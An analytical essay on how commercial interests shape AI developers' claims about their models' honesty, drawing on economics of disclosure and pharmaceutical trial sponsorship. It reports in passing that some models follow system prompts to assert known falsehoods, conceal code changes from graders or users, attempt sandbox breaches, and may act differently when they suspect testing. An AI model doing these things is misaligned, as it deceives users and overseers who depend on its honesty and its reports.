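# Commercial conflicts of interest in AI developers' claims about their models' honesty

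## What developers claim about their models' honesty, and what they gain from the claim

Much of what the public knows about how honest, accurate and safe large AI models are comes from the companies that build and sell them. These companies publish it in advertisements, launch posts and *system cards*, which are documents released with a model that describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Favourable reports bring in customers and investors, and the company usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. Medical ethics calls this a conflict of interest, and drug, tobacco and car makers have all had the same conflict with their own products.

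Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a typical claim on its Transparency Hub, a public page that condenses its system cards. Anthropic (2026) reports there that an automated audit found its September 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.1, "somewhat more honest" than its predecessors and less prone to hallucinate (state false or invented things as fact). In a longer document on the same model, Anthropic calls it "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". Under certain conditions, it more often follows a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) to assert claims it knows to be false.

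Both statements can be true, since a model can improve on most kinds of misleading behaviour and get worse on one. But the Hub's paragraph on the audit omits the result under pressure. Someone who read only that paragraph could fairly conclude that Mythos 5.1 did better than older Claude models on tests that Anthropic designed and ran, but not that the model is honest in any absolute sense or would stay honest when a customer instructs it to mislead. Anthropic does report such a result in the Hub for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did worse than its predecessor on MASK, a public test of this kind of pressure.

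### Honesty, accuracy, calibration and safety

A model is *honest* if it does not assert what it represents as false and does not try to create false beliefs. *Accuracy* is how often its answers are correct, whatever the model "believes". Suppose a model's training data ends before an election, and it names the defeated minister as the current one. The answer is wrong but honest. A model can also mislead a user with correct work. Anthropic gives its models programming tasks for which a finished fix is already available, for instance in a newer version of the software, and measures how often the model uses the fix without telling the user. The code works, but the user has a false idea of where it came from.

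*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives 100 answers with 70% confidence and gets 70 of them right is well calibrated. A model that gives 100 answers with 100% confidence and gets 90 right is more accurate but worse calibrated.

*Safety* concerns harm. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 would cross the limits of a sandbox (a walled-off computer environment), the model tried to in 1.5% of cases and clearly reported each attempt afterwards. The attempts were small breaches of safety, but the model was honest about them. A model that refuses a dangerous request by pretending not to know the answer is acting safely but dishonestly.

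A model's accuracy and its number of false answers can rise together, because a model can also *abstain* by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. On factual questions across 41 subjects, Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 and also slightly more wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose an older model gets 45 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and declines 40, while a newer model gets 57 right and 18 wrong, and declines 25. Accuracy rises from 45% to 57%. The hallucination rate rises from 15% to 18% as a share of all questions, but falls from 25% to 24% as a share of the questions each model tried to answer. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures.

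### Four kinds of claim

Developer claims, meaning a company's public statements about its own model, vary widely in how far readers can check them. Slogans give readers nothing to check because they name no test that the model could fail. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 as a model that the company had "made safe for general use", and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* carries the heading "A new standard for professional work". Honesty has also served as a slogan. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 with the promise of "more honesty about its own progress", in a post that NewsX (2026) reproduced. Peters (2026), in *Claude’s new model is more ‘honest’ when it messes up*, described the company as "touting" the quality.

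Comparisons with older or rival models are more informative, though often less than they seem. WeRSM's *Claude Opus 4.8 Comes With Honesty As Its Killer Feature* reported that, at the same launch, Anthropic said Opus 4.8 was "around 4x less likely than its predecessor" to let flaws in its own code pass unremarked. That could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%, a difference that would matter to a software firm.

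When developers compare their models with rivals', the test conditions may also differ. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks (7.4% of the exam) that used a fallback model. If Fable had averaged 50 points on the 113 tasks, its score on all 122 could be anywhere from 46.3 to 53.7, and Astra's lead could be anywhere from 1.8 to 9.2 points.

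Benchmark figures look more exact, but they can cover a narrow set of cases. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives one in its headline without saying there what it is a percentage of. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5.5 mentioned hidden code changes 96.2% of the time when asked to summarise records of training sessions in which Claude had already hidden a change from the automated grader. This figure measures how often the model discloses a concealed change, not how often models conceal things in the first place.

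The remaining kind of claim is the risk judgement in a system card, an overall rating that a developer chooses after weighing many results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk, the risk that it behaves in ways the company did not intend, as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its general estimate from "very low" to "low", after incidents during cybersecurity testing made it less certain. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, released in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed that the model more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

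Outsiders have trouble saying what would make a risk description such as "low" wrong. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) at first described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, and corrected the summary sixteen days after the release. The error overstated the risk, so self-interest does not explain it. But it suggests that readers without access to the reasoning behind the two phrases would struggle to tell them apart.

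The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, calls the judgements "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), meaning that Anthropic gathers data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are right. He tentatively accepted the judgement of "low" for Mythos 5.2 but disputed a separate finding that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic also writes the thresholds. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that it had made a threshold for biological and chemical weapons harder to reach, a change that its policy document called a revision and its system card called a clarification.

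### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, adopted nearly the same definition in a 2009 report and emphasised that a conflict exists where circumstances create a risk of undue influence, whether or not any influence occurs.

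The term "conflict of interest" describes a situation. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, whether or not anyone can prove she would rule unfairly. Thompson reasoned that outsiders cannot see motives, and often the person concerned cannot either, so a rule that required proof of bad motive would rarely apply. He added that the secondary interest is usually legitimate. Doctors have to earn a living, and AI developers have to sell something to pay for their computers. Saying that OpenAI or Anthropic has a conflict of interest when it reports on its own models does not mean that anyone there is lying, and a given report may still be true or false.

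The Institute of Medicine also said that a conflict is more severe when the secondary interest is large, the person judging has wide discretion, and much depends on the result. By that standard, the risk judgement deserves more suspicion than the benchmark figure. A developer reporting a result from a public test with fixed scoring has some discretion, mainly over which test and settings to use. It has much more discretion when choosing between "low" and "very low" risk, and its decision to release the model may depend on that choice.

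The concept of a conflict of interest applies imperfectly to developers' claims about their models. A doctor owes a duty to the patient, while people expect advertisers to praise their own products. The concept fits system cards best, because developers offer them as assessments that other people may rely on.

### What a favourable claim earns

The most direct gain is sales to businesses. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, reported OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that business customers bring in the bulk of the company's revenue. Anthropic had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year to it in September 2026, against some 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Customers of this sort put a model's work in front of their own clients and bear the cost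 when it is wrong. OpenAI accordingly advertised that Astra passed a legal benchmark at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2, and on that benchmark a submission with an invented citation scores zero. (A submission can also fail because it misses a requirement, so the pass rate is not a hallucination rate.)

Developers also have the value of their companies at stake. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The offering and a private placement together raised some $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that in early December OpenAI was still raising money and had moved its own listing to the first half of 2027. It was seeking up to $20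 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors had shown less interest than it expected in a larger round at a higher price.

How well a single model sells can matter a lot to a developer's revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal target. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), attributed much of the shortfall to weak interest in GPT-6.2. Nobody has shown that doubts about the model's honesty played a part, but a company in that position has little incentive to publish a bad result about its newest model.

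Staff equity gives individual employees the same interest. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and the listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) gave each founder's holding as 3.6% to 3.7% of the voting common shares. One co-founder, Christopher Olah, leads research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and Anthropic uses such research when it assesses its models' safety. Olah therefore has a plain conflict of interest in Thompson's sense, however scrupulous he is.

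Release deadlines give developers a reason to want a quick answer as well as a favourable one. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively in order to release the model "both safely and quickly". It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI responded eight days later with GPT-6.2 and a comparison of the two models. In December Brockman told OpenAI's staff that most projects should aim for results within about six months. An assessor who finds a problem in the week before a launch has to ask for a delay, and everyone else at the company has a reason to hope the problem is small.

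The wish to avoid regulation is harder to document. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) listed regulation among investors' worries and noted that fears of closer scrutiny had grown after the US midterm elections. A developer that can point to its own thorough tests can argue that the law need not require any. This gives it a motive to make its tests look adequate, but the motive alone is not evidence that any particular company has done so.

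### Why buyers cannot easily check

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni, explains why customers often fail to punish a seller who exaggerates. Buyers can judge some qualities before the purchase, such as the colour of a coat, and others through use, such as the taste of tinned fish. They cannot judge what Darby and Karni called *credence* qualities even after normal use. In the paper's example, a patient whose appendix is removed recovers whether or not the operation was necessary, and does not learn whether it was. Darby and Karni were especially interested in repair shops, where the same firm diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. An AI developer that sells a model and also certifies its honesty has a similar dual role.

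Customers can partly judge a model's accuracy by using it. They can see whether its code runs, and a lawyer can look up a citation. A firm can also check a random sample of answers. If it checks 300 and finds none false, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1% (three divided by 300). At ten minutes an answer, this takes 50 hours.

This method is hard to apply to honesty. A false answer in the sample may be an innocent mistake. To call it dishonest, the firm would need to know what the model itself represented as true, which requires special tests or access to the model's internals. Successful deception also leaves the customer satisfied. If a coding agent makes a change to pass a test and hides it, the user sees only that the test passed. Honesty is therefore close to a pure credence good, and most buyers have to rely on someone else's word for it.

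### Pressures in the other direction

Developers also lose by exaggerating. A large customer pays every month and can move to a competitor, so a developer caught exaggerating may lose years of revenue. It can also lose customers who were never deceived, because reviewers like Mowshowitz go through each system card and publish their complaints within days. Both pressures depend on somebody discovering the exaggeration, which makes them weaker for claims about honesty than for claims about speed or price. Exaggeration also exposes developers to legal liability, and a public listing increases that exposure. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. Such warnings also protect a company against investors who might later sue.

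Developers can also benefit commercially from sounding cautious. A bank choosing between two models may well prefer the developer that talks more about risk. A restriction may also serve both safety and business. Anthropic limited the use of Fable 5 for developing other frontier language models. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, it said the reason was concern about speeding up AI development as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, interpreted the limits as a way to keep rivals from using the model to train their own. The two explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone which motives were behind it.

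Warnings about dangerous abilities need the most careful reading, because they sound like admissions but can also attract customers. Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 said that people could misuse such capabilities "to cause serious damage" and that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. According to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 met the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and planned to support approved defensive research with the model. A company that defends networks wants the most capable tool it can get, so it would take these warnings as a recommendation. Admitting that a model is less honest under pressure would not attract customers in this way, except perhaps a few businesses that want a model to say whatever they tell it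 to.

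## How much a statement by an interested party should change a belief

Buyers who cannot test a model's honesty have to decide how far to believe what its developer says about it. Philosophers treat this as a problem about testimony, and economists have studied it in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. Both have worked out fairly exactly when to believe a statement even though the speaker profits from it.

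### Sincerity and competence

A speaker can mislead a listener by lying or by being mistaken, so a listener who takes someone's word assumes both sincerity (the speaker believes it) and competence (the speaker is in a position to know). In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks the reader to imagine resting in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. It is reasonable to believe the speaker until one looks up and sees that they are wearing a blindfold, because they may be sincere but cannot know what is passing.

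If a model behaves honestly only when it recognises a test, the developer's staff will see good results and report in good faith that the model is honest, even though it isn't.

A financial interest gives people a reason to lie. Goldman adds that it can also distort their opinions, making them less likely to be accurate "even if sincere". He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap alone does not show whether the company-sponsored researchers knowingly slanted their conclusions or sincerely believed in methods that happened to favour the drug. Staff at an AI company who expect a good result could innocently introduce a similar bias by checking bad results for errors more thoroughly than good ones.

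### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a statement is how many times more likely someone is to make it if it is true than if it is false. To update her belief, a listener converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that a new model is honest, which gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the model is honest, its developer will advertise it as honest with probability, say, 0.98. If it is dishonest, the developer will still do so with probability 0.90, because it may not have noticed the problem or may prefer not to mention it. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.90, or about 1.09, so her odds rise from 1.5 to 1.63. Her belief rises only from 60% to 62%, because the developer was very likely to make the claim whether or not the model was honest.

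Suppose she learns the result of a test that honest models pass with probability 0.90 and dishonest ones with probability 0.20. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises her odds from 1.5 to 6.75 and her belief from 60% to 87%. A fail has a ratio of 0.10 divided by 0.80, or 0.125, and would lower her belief to 16%. A pass raises her belief so much because a dishonest model would probably have failed.

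The developer's silence would have lowered her belief that the model is honest to 23%, because the developer of an honest model stays silent with probability 0.02 and the developer of a dishonest model with probability 0.10. But with these numbers, the developer stays silent only about 5% of the time.

All these probabilities are invented, and people would argue most about the 0.90, which combines failures of competence with failures of sincerity. For example, the developer's own tests might miss the problem in 70% of dishonest models, which it would then sincerely advertise as honest with the usual probability of 0.98. In the other 30%, it might find the problem and still advertise the model as honest 71% of the time. Together these give about 0.90.

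If this developer became perfectly sincere and made no claim when it found a problem, its claim would raise the buyer's belief to 68% instead of 62%. If its tests became perfect but it went on hiding bad results as often as before, the claim would raise her belief to 67%. A buyer who is convinced that a company's staff are decent people therefore still needs to know whether their tests would have caught a dishonest model.

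### Repetition and track records

News outlets and commentators often repeat a developer's claim, as NewsX did when it reproduced Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.8. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show why such repetition should not count as further evidence. The ratio for two people's statements together is the ratio for the first multiplied by the ratio for the second given that the first has already spoken. If the second person repeats whatever the first one says, he is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false, so his ratio is 1 and the combined ratio stays the same. Ten outlets that copy one launch post therefore leave the buyer at 62%. If she wrongly treated them as ten independent witnesses, she would multiply by 1.09 ten times and arrive at 78%.

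Goldman points out that even a second speaker who agrees with the first only 80% or 40% of the time adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree with a false claim as with a true one. To add evidence, he has to be more likely to agree when the claim is true. He might run his own experiment, or look for holes in the first speaker's reasons and find none. A reviewer who endorses 80% of developers' true claims about honesty and 40% of their false ones has a ratio of 2. After the developer's claim, his endorsement would raise the buyer's confidence from 62% to 77%.

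Goldman wrote for people who have to choose between two experts who disagree in a field that they themselves do not understand. He lists five kinds of evidence they can use:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- the agreement of further experts
- other experts' appraisals of the two, including their formal credentials
- the interests and biases of each
- each expert's past record of being right

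Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a layperson has for judging the expert. He argues that laypeople can sometimes check that record without expertise, because a question that is hard now may be easy later. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such questions right must know something that others do not.

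A developer's clean track record deserves little weight when judging its claims about its models' honesty, because customers can seldom check such claims, even later. The developer could exaggerate for years without being caught. A record deserves more weight when claims that were hard to check at the time later became easy to check, for instance when a customer audited a year's worth of a model's code for changes the model had hidden.

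Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they share an interest. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders because it competes for funds, and that outsiders will have trouble noticing. If every large developer reported that models in general were becoming more honest, a buyer could not treat the reports as independent opinions, because the developers all sell models and may use similar tests.

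### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* is a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much information such a statement can convey. In its model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both.

If a sender and a receiver want exactly the same thing, the sender can tell the receiver everything and the receiver can believe it. If their interests are directly opposed, the receiver learns nothing useful, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describes as equivalent to babbling. When their interests partly align, Sobel and Crawford found that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

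Suppose, for example, that a model's honesty score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that only the developer knows it. The buyer wants to estimate the score correctly. The developer wants her estimate to be 10 points too high, but no higher, since customers who expect too much will complain. The developer cannot credibly announce an exact score. If buyers believed such announcements, every developer would add 10 points to the true score, and buyers would soon stop believing them.

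The developer can, however, credibly say "low" for scores from 0 to 30 and "high" for anything above. A buyer who hears "low" estimates 15, the middle of the range, and one who hears "high" estimates 65. A developer whose model scores 29 would like the buyer to estimate 39, which is 10 points too high. That is 24 points from 15 and 26 points from 65, so the developer does better by truthfully saying "low". At a score of 31 it would like an estimate of 41, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully says "high". With a bias of 10 points, no finer scale is credible. With a bias of 25 points or more, the buyer learns nothing even from "low" or "high".

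Many developers probably want buyers to think as well of the model as possible. If so, their cheap talk conveys nothing about the model. If "our most honest model yet" increased sales more than a humbler phrase, every developer would use it, including those with dishonest models. This is why the first claim in the worked example had a likelihood ratio so close to 1.

A developer that uses imprecise terms, such as a risk rating of "low", is not always being evasive. A figure of 0.7% would be no more informative if nobody outside the company could check it.

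### When silence is bad news

Developers also make claims that others can check, at least in principle. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." This is hard to check because nobody knows exactly what "best" means, but it is easy to check where he went to medical school and how many malpractice suits he faces. A slogan about honesty resembles the doctor's boast, while a score on a named public test, with the settings given, resembles the facts about his school and lawsuits.

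Grossman concluded that when buyers can check a seller's statements, the seller will reveal everything, including bad news, even if no law requires it. In his example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box, which can hold up to 100. He may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even one apple could have said "at least one" and charged more. If he says "at least six", she concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Since buyers always assume the worst that fits his words, he does best to state the true number.

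Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about his product but cannot misreport it. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The argument implies that if everyone knew an AI developer had run an honesty test, but the developer did not publish the score, buyers should assume the score was terrible.

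Both economists assumed that buyers know which facts the seller has information about. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledged that buyers in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which real buyers usually cannot do.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price. In the one relevant here, investors don't know whether the manager has any information, so they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

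Suppose that half of all developers have run an honesty test, and that the others cannot prove that they have not. Scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Buyers who see no score cannot assume that the developer is hiding a zero, because many silent developers have nothing to report. Developers will then publish scores above about 41 and hide lower ones, and buyers will treat silence like a score of 41. That is the average across silent developers, who include those that never ran the test, whose models would have scored 50 on average, and those that are hiding a score, which averages about 21.

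A developer whose model scored 10 therefore gains 31 points by keeping quiet. Developers that never ran the test lose 9 points, because buyers suspect them of hiding a low score. If 90% of developers had run the test, buyers would assume a silent developer's model scored only 24. If all of them had, and everyone knew it, buyers would assume a score of zero, as in Grossman's example.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a buyer who knows neither the quality of a product nor how much the seller knows about it. Buyers of AI models are often in this position. They cannot tell from a system card whether the developer ran an internal test that it never mentioned. The omission is easier to notice if the developer reported the same test for its previous model, and a reader is then right to be suspicious.

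Publishing good news can also backfire. Harbaugh and To (2005) showed that when even fairly mediocre senders can get good news, the worst of them have the most reason to announce it, so the announcement can make a sender look bad. They tested the idea on academics' use of titles such as "Dr" and "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. A developer that advertises its score on an easy test runs the same risk, because readers may wonder why it did not choose a harder one. Harbaugh and To found that the sender can do better if a third party discloses the news.

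### Selective reporting

*Selective reporting* means publishing favourable results and leaving out, delaying or recasting the others. This can create a false overall picture even if every published figure is true.

Suppose a developer runs ten independent honesty tests on a mediocre model, and each has a 20% chance of giving a flattering result by luck. The chance that none of them does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the developer has an 89% chance of getting at least one flattering result to advertise. It also has a 32% chance of getting three or more, which would look like a pattern.

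How much a reader should believe one flattering result depends on how many tests the developer ran. Suppose a good model gets a flattering result on each test with probability 0.8, and the reader starts out 60% confident that the model is good. If the developer publishes one flattering result whenever it gets at least one, the reader's belief should change as follows.

| Tests run | Chance that a mediocre model gets at least one flattering result | Reader's belief that the model is good after seeing one |
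|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 86% |
| 3 | 49% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 69% |
| 10 | 89% | 63% |
| 20 | 99% | 60% |

The published result looks the same however many tests the developer ran, but it is strong evidence after one test and no better evidence than a slogan after twenty. A developer can get the same effect by running one test twenty times with different prompts or scoring rules and publishing the best run. A company can also select earlier, by funding outside researchers whose methods tend to give the results it likes, as tobacco companies did.

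The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but tests written by one team usually are not. If all ten had the same flaw and always gave the same result, the mediocre model's chance of a flattering result would be 20%, however many of them the developer ran. For a real set of tests, the chance will normally lie between 20% and 89%. If the tests always agree, an honest developer gains nothing from running more of them either, because ten good results are no stronger evidence than one.

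Milgrom also studied a salesman who has many results but can show the buyer only a few, because she does not have time to take in more. He shows her the most favourable ones. A rational buyer expects this and assumes that none of the hidden results is better than the worst one she has seen. She needs to know how many tests there were to adjust for the hidden results. If she sees three good scores and knows that there were ten tests, she will be properly cautious about the other seven.

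### Costly signals

A seller who cannot prove that his product is good can sometimes do something that would be unprofitable if the product were bad. In the classic analysis, *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked why employers pay more for educated workers when they cannot observe ability directly.

In his example, workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and those in the other are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, in money and effort together. Education does not make anyone more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who got the education would spend 1.5 and keep 0.5, so he takes the wage of 1 instead. A more productive worker would spend only 0.75 and keep 1.25, so he gets the education. The employer's belief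 that educated workers are more productive is therefore correct.

This works only if the required amount of education is between 1 and 2 units, because everyone would meet a lower requirement and nobody would meet a higher one. Spence also stressed that the signal must be easier for the better group to acquire. If it were equally hard for both groups, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

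Money spent on a product launch is a weak signal of a model's honesty, since a large advertising campaign costs about the same whether or not the model is honest. A promise to compensate customers whom the model deceives may be a stronger signal, because a developer with an honest model expects to pay less compensation.

Suppose that a developer could promise to compensate customers deceived by its model, and would gain $50 million in sales if buyers believed the model to be honest. If it expected to pay $10 million in compensation for an honest model and $80 million for a dishonest one, it would make the promise only for the honest one, so buyers could correctly infer that a model sold with the promise was honest. If it expected to pay only $30 million for the dishonest model, it would make the promise in both cases, and buyers could learn nothing from it. Expected payments can be that low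 simply because few customers discover the deception.

Grossman made a related point about warranties. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can stand in for a guarantee of quality. Dishonesty in an AI model seldom produces anything as obvious as a breakdown. A developer could offer a warranty against invented legal citations, which a court or an opposing lawyer will quickly find, but a warranty against a model hiding what it did would be much harder to write.

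Reputation can partly replace such signals. Spence's job seekers enter the market too rarely to have reason to build a reputation for honesty, whereas large AI developers release several models a year. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, to verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold information but not lie. Most developers' claims about their models' honesty fall between the two, because a company that publishes a false score risks lawsuits and lost customers.

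### Is it an ad hominem fallacy?

One may object that this judges the speaker instead of the claim. Whether a model is honest does not depend on whether a company or a university reports the test result. On this view, dismissing Anthropic's or OpenAI's figures because the company makes money from them is an ad hominem fallacy.

When readers can check an argument themselves, they can ignore its author's interests in judging whether it is correct. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid whether or not its author took bribes. Similarly, if a developer published every prompt, every answer and the scoring rules for a test, a reader could verify the score without considering the company's interest. That interest would still be relevant to judging whether the company had run other tests and left them out.

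Readers have to take most of what developers say about their models' honesty partly on trust, because they usually cannot repeat the tests or see the results that the company did not publish. The company's reliability therefore becomes part of the evidence. Goldman takes it as common sense that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person's credibility suffers. Courts accept the same reasoning when they let lawyers question witnesses about who is paying them.

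An interest is a reason to give a claim less weight, by moving its likelihood ratio closer to 1, but not a reason to believe the opposite. In the worked example, the developer's claim still raised the buyer's belief from 60% to 62%. A reader would commit the fallacy by concluding that the model must be dishonest because its developer profits from calling it honest, or by applying the discount only to companies she disliked. A rival that calls the model dishonest stands to gain customers, so its accusation needs the same discount.

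## Drug companies that test their own drugs

Medicine has the fullest measurements of how a sponsor's interest affects published results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s, covering many thousands of clinical trials. A drug company's position is much like an AI developer's, because it pays for many of the trials that show whether its product works, and often designs and runs them too. It can do a great deal to get a favourable result without falsifying data.

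### Where a sponsor can tilt a trial

A company that sponsors a drug trial can influence the choices at every step. The trial starts with a protocol, a plan that sets out which patients may take part, what they will receive and how the researchers will measure the effect. The researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or to a *comparator*, which is either a placebo (a dummy pill) or a rival drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving which treatment. Statisticians then compare the groups, and the authors write a paper.

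In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues examined design choices in trials that compared newer antipsychotics, drugs for schizophrenia, directly with one another. One obvious way for a company to favor its own drug was to test the rival's at a poor dose. Studies in the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without helping patients more. Some competitors' trials nevertheless allowed up to 12 mg, while risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was its most effective dose.

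A short trial can also favor olanzapine over risperidone. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone in steps, which olanzapine doesn't require, so the trial may end before risperidone has had its full effect. The choice of patients can help the newer drug too. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several of its competitors came to trial, so a trial could include patients whom risperidone had already failed to help, which would favor the competitor. Heres and colleagues found that researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients.

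The sponsor also chooses the *primary outcome*, the measure that decides whether the trial has succeeded. A company whose drug is known to cause little weight gain can make weight gain the primary outcome and pick a rival known to cause a lot. It can also set out to show only that its drug is "not inferior", which requires setting the smallest effect that still counts as good enough. Heres and colleagues criticised trials that set this minimum at just over 60% of the rival's effect. If the rival lowered symptom scores by 20 points, such a trial could declare a drug not inferior even though its true effect might be as small as 12 or 13 points.

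If the primary outcome is disappointing, authors can present a more flattering measure as if it had been the main one. This is called *outcome switching*. It works because one of many measures will probably look good by luck, and running many honesty tests works for the same reason.

The analysis also leaves room for choices that favor the drug, such as how to treat patients who drop out. Statisticians can ignore these patients or carry each one's last score forward to the end of the trial, and authors can feature whichever method gives the better result. A few patients may decide the outcome. *Duty to Warn* describes a trial of the antidepressant citalopram in which nine young participants took the drug without proper blinding. The protocol required leaving such patients out of the analysis, but the published paper counted eight of them. With them, citalopram beat the placebo at p = 0.038,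 meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least that large 3.8% of the time. Without them, the figure was 0.052, just over the usual limit of 0.05. Including the eight patients turned a failed trial into a successful one, although it hardly changed the strength of the evidence.

Finally, the company can leave a trial unpublished or publish it several times. Heres and colleagues found conference posters about one trial that listed different first authors, so readers could mistake them for independent studies.

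### How often the sponsor's drug wins

Heres and colleagues found 42 reports of head-to-head trials, 33 of them with company funding. Thirty of the company-funded reports had abstracts suitable for a blind rating, in which two physicians judged which drug came out better without seeing the drugs' names or doses. They rated the sponsor's drug better in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%). Peer review made no visible difference, since the sponsor's drug was also rated better in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts.

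Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid for them. In some cases both conclusions could be right, because one drug may relieve symptoms better while the other causes less weight gain. But a doctor who read only one company's trials would have got a one-sided view. Heres and colleagues stressed that they could not prove the design choices had changed the results. They considered most of the problems subtle and saw no deliberate attempt to mislead.

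Sponsors that found their own drug better were not always wrong. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies and found that olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone, and risperidone more than quetiapine. Olanzapine's maker therefore seems to have had a real advantage to report, although pooling cannot remove a bias that many of the trials share.

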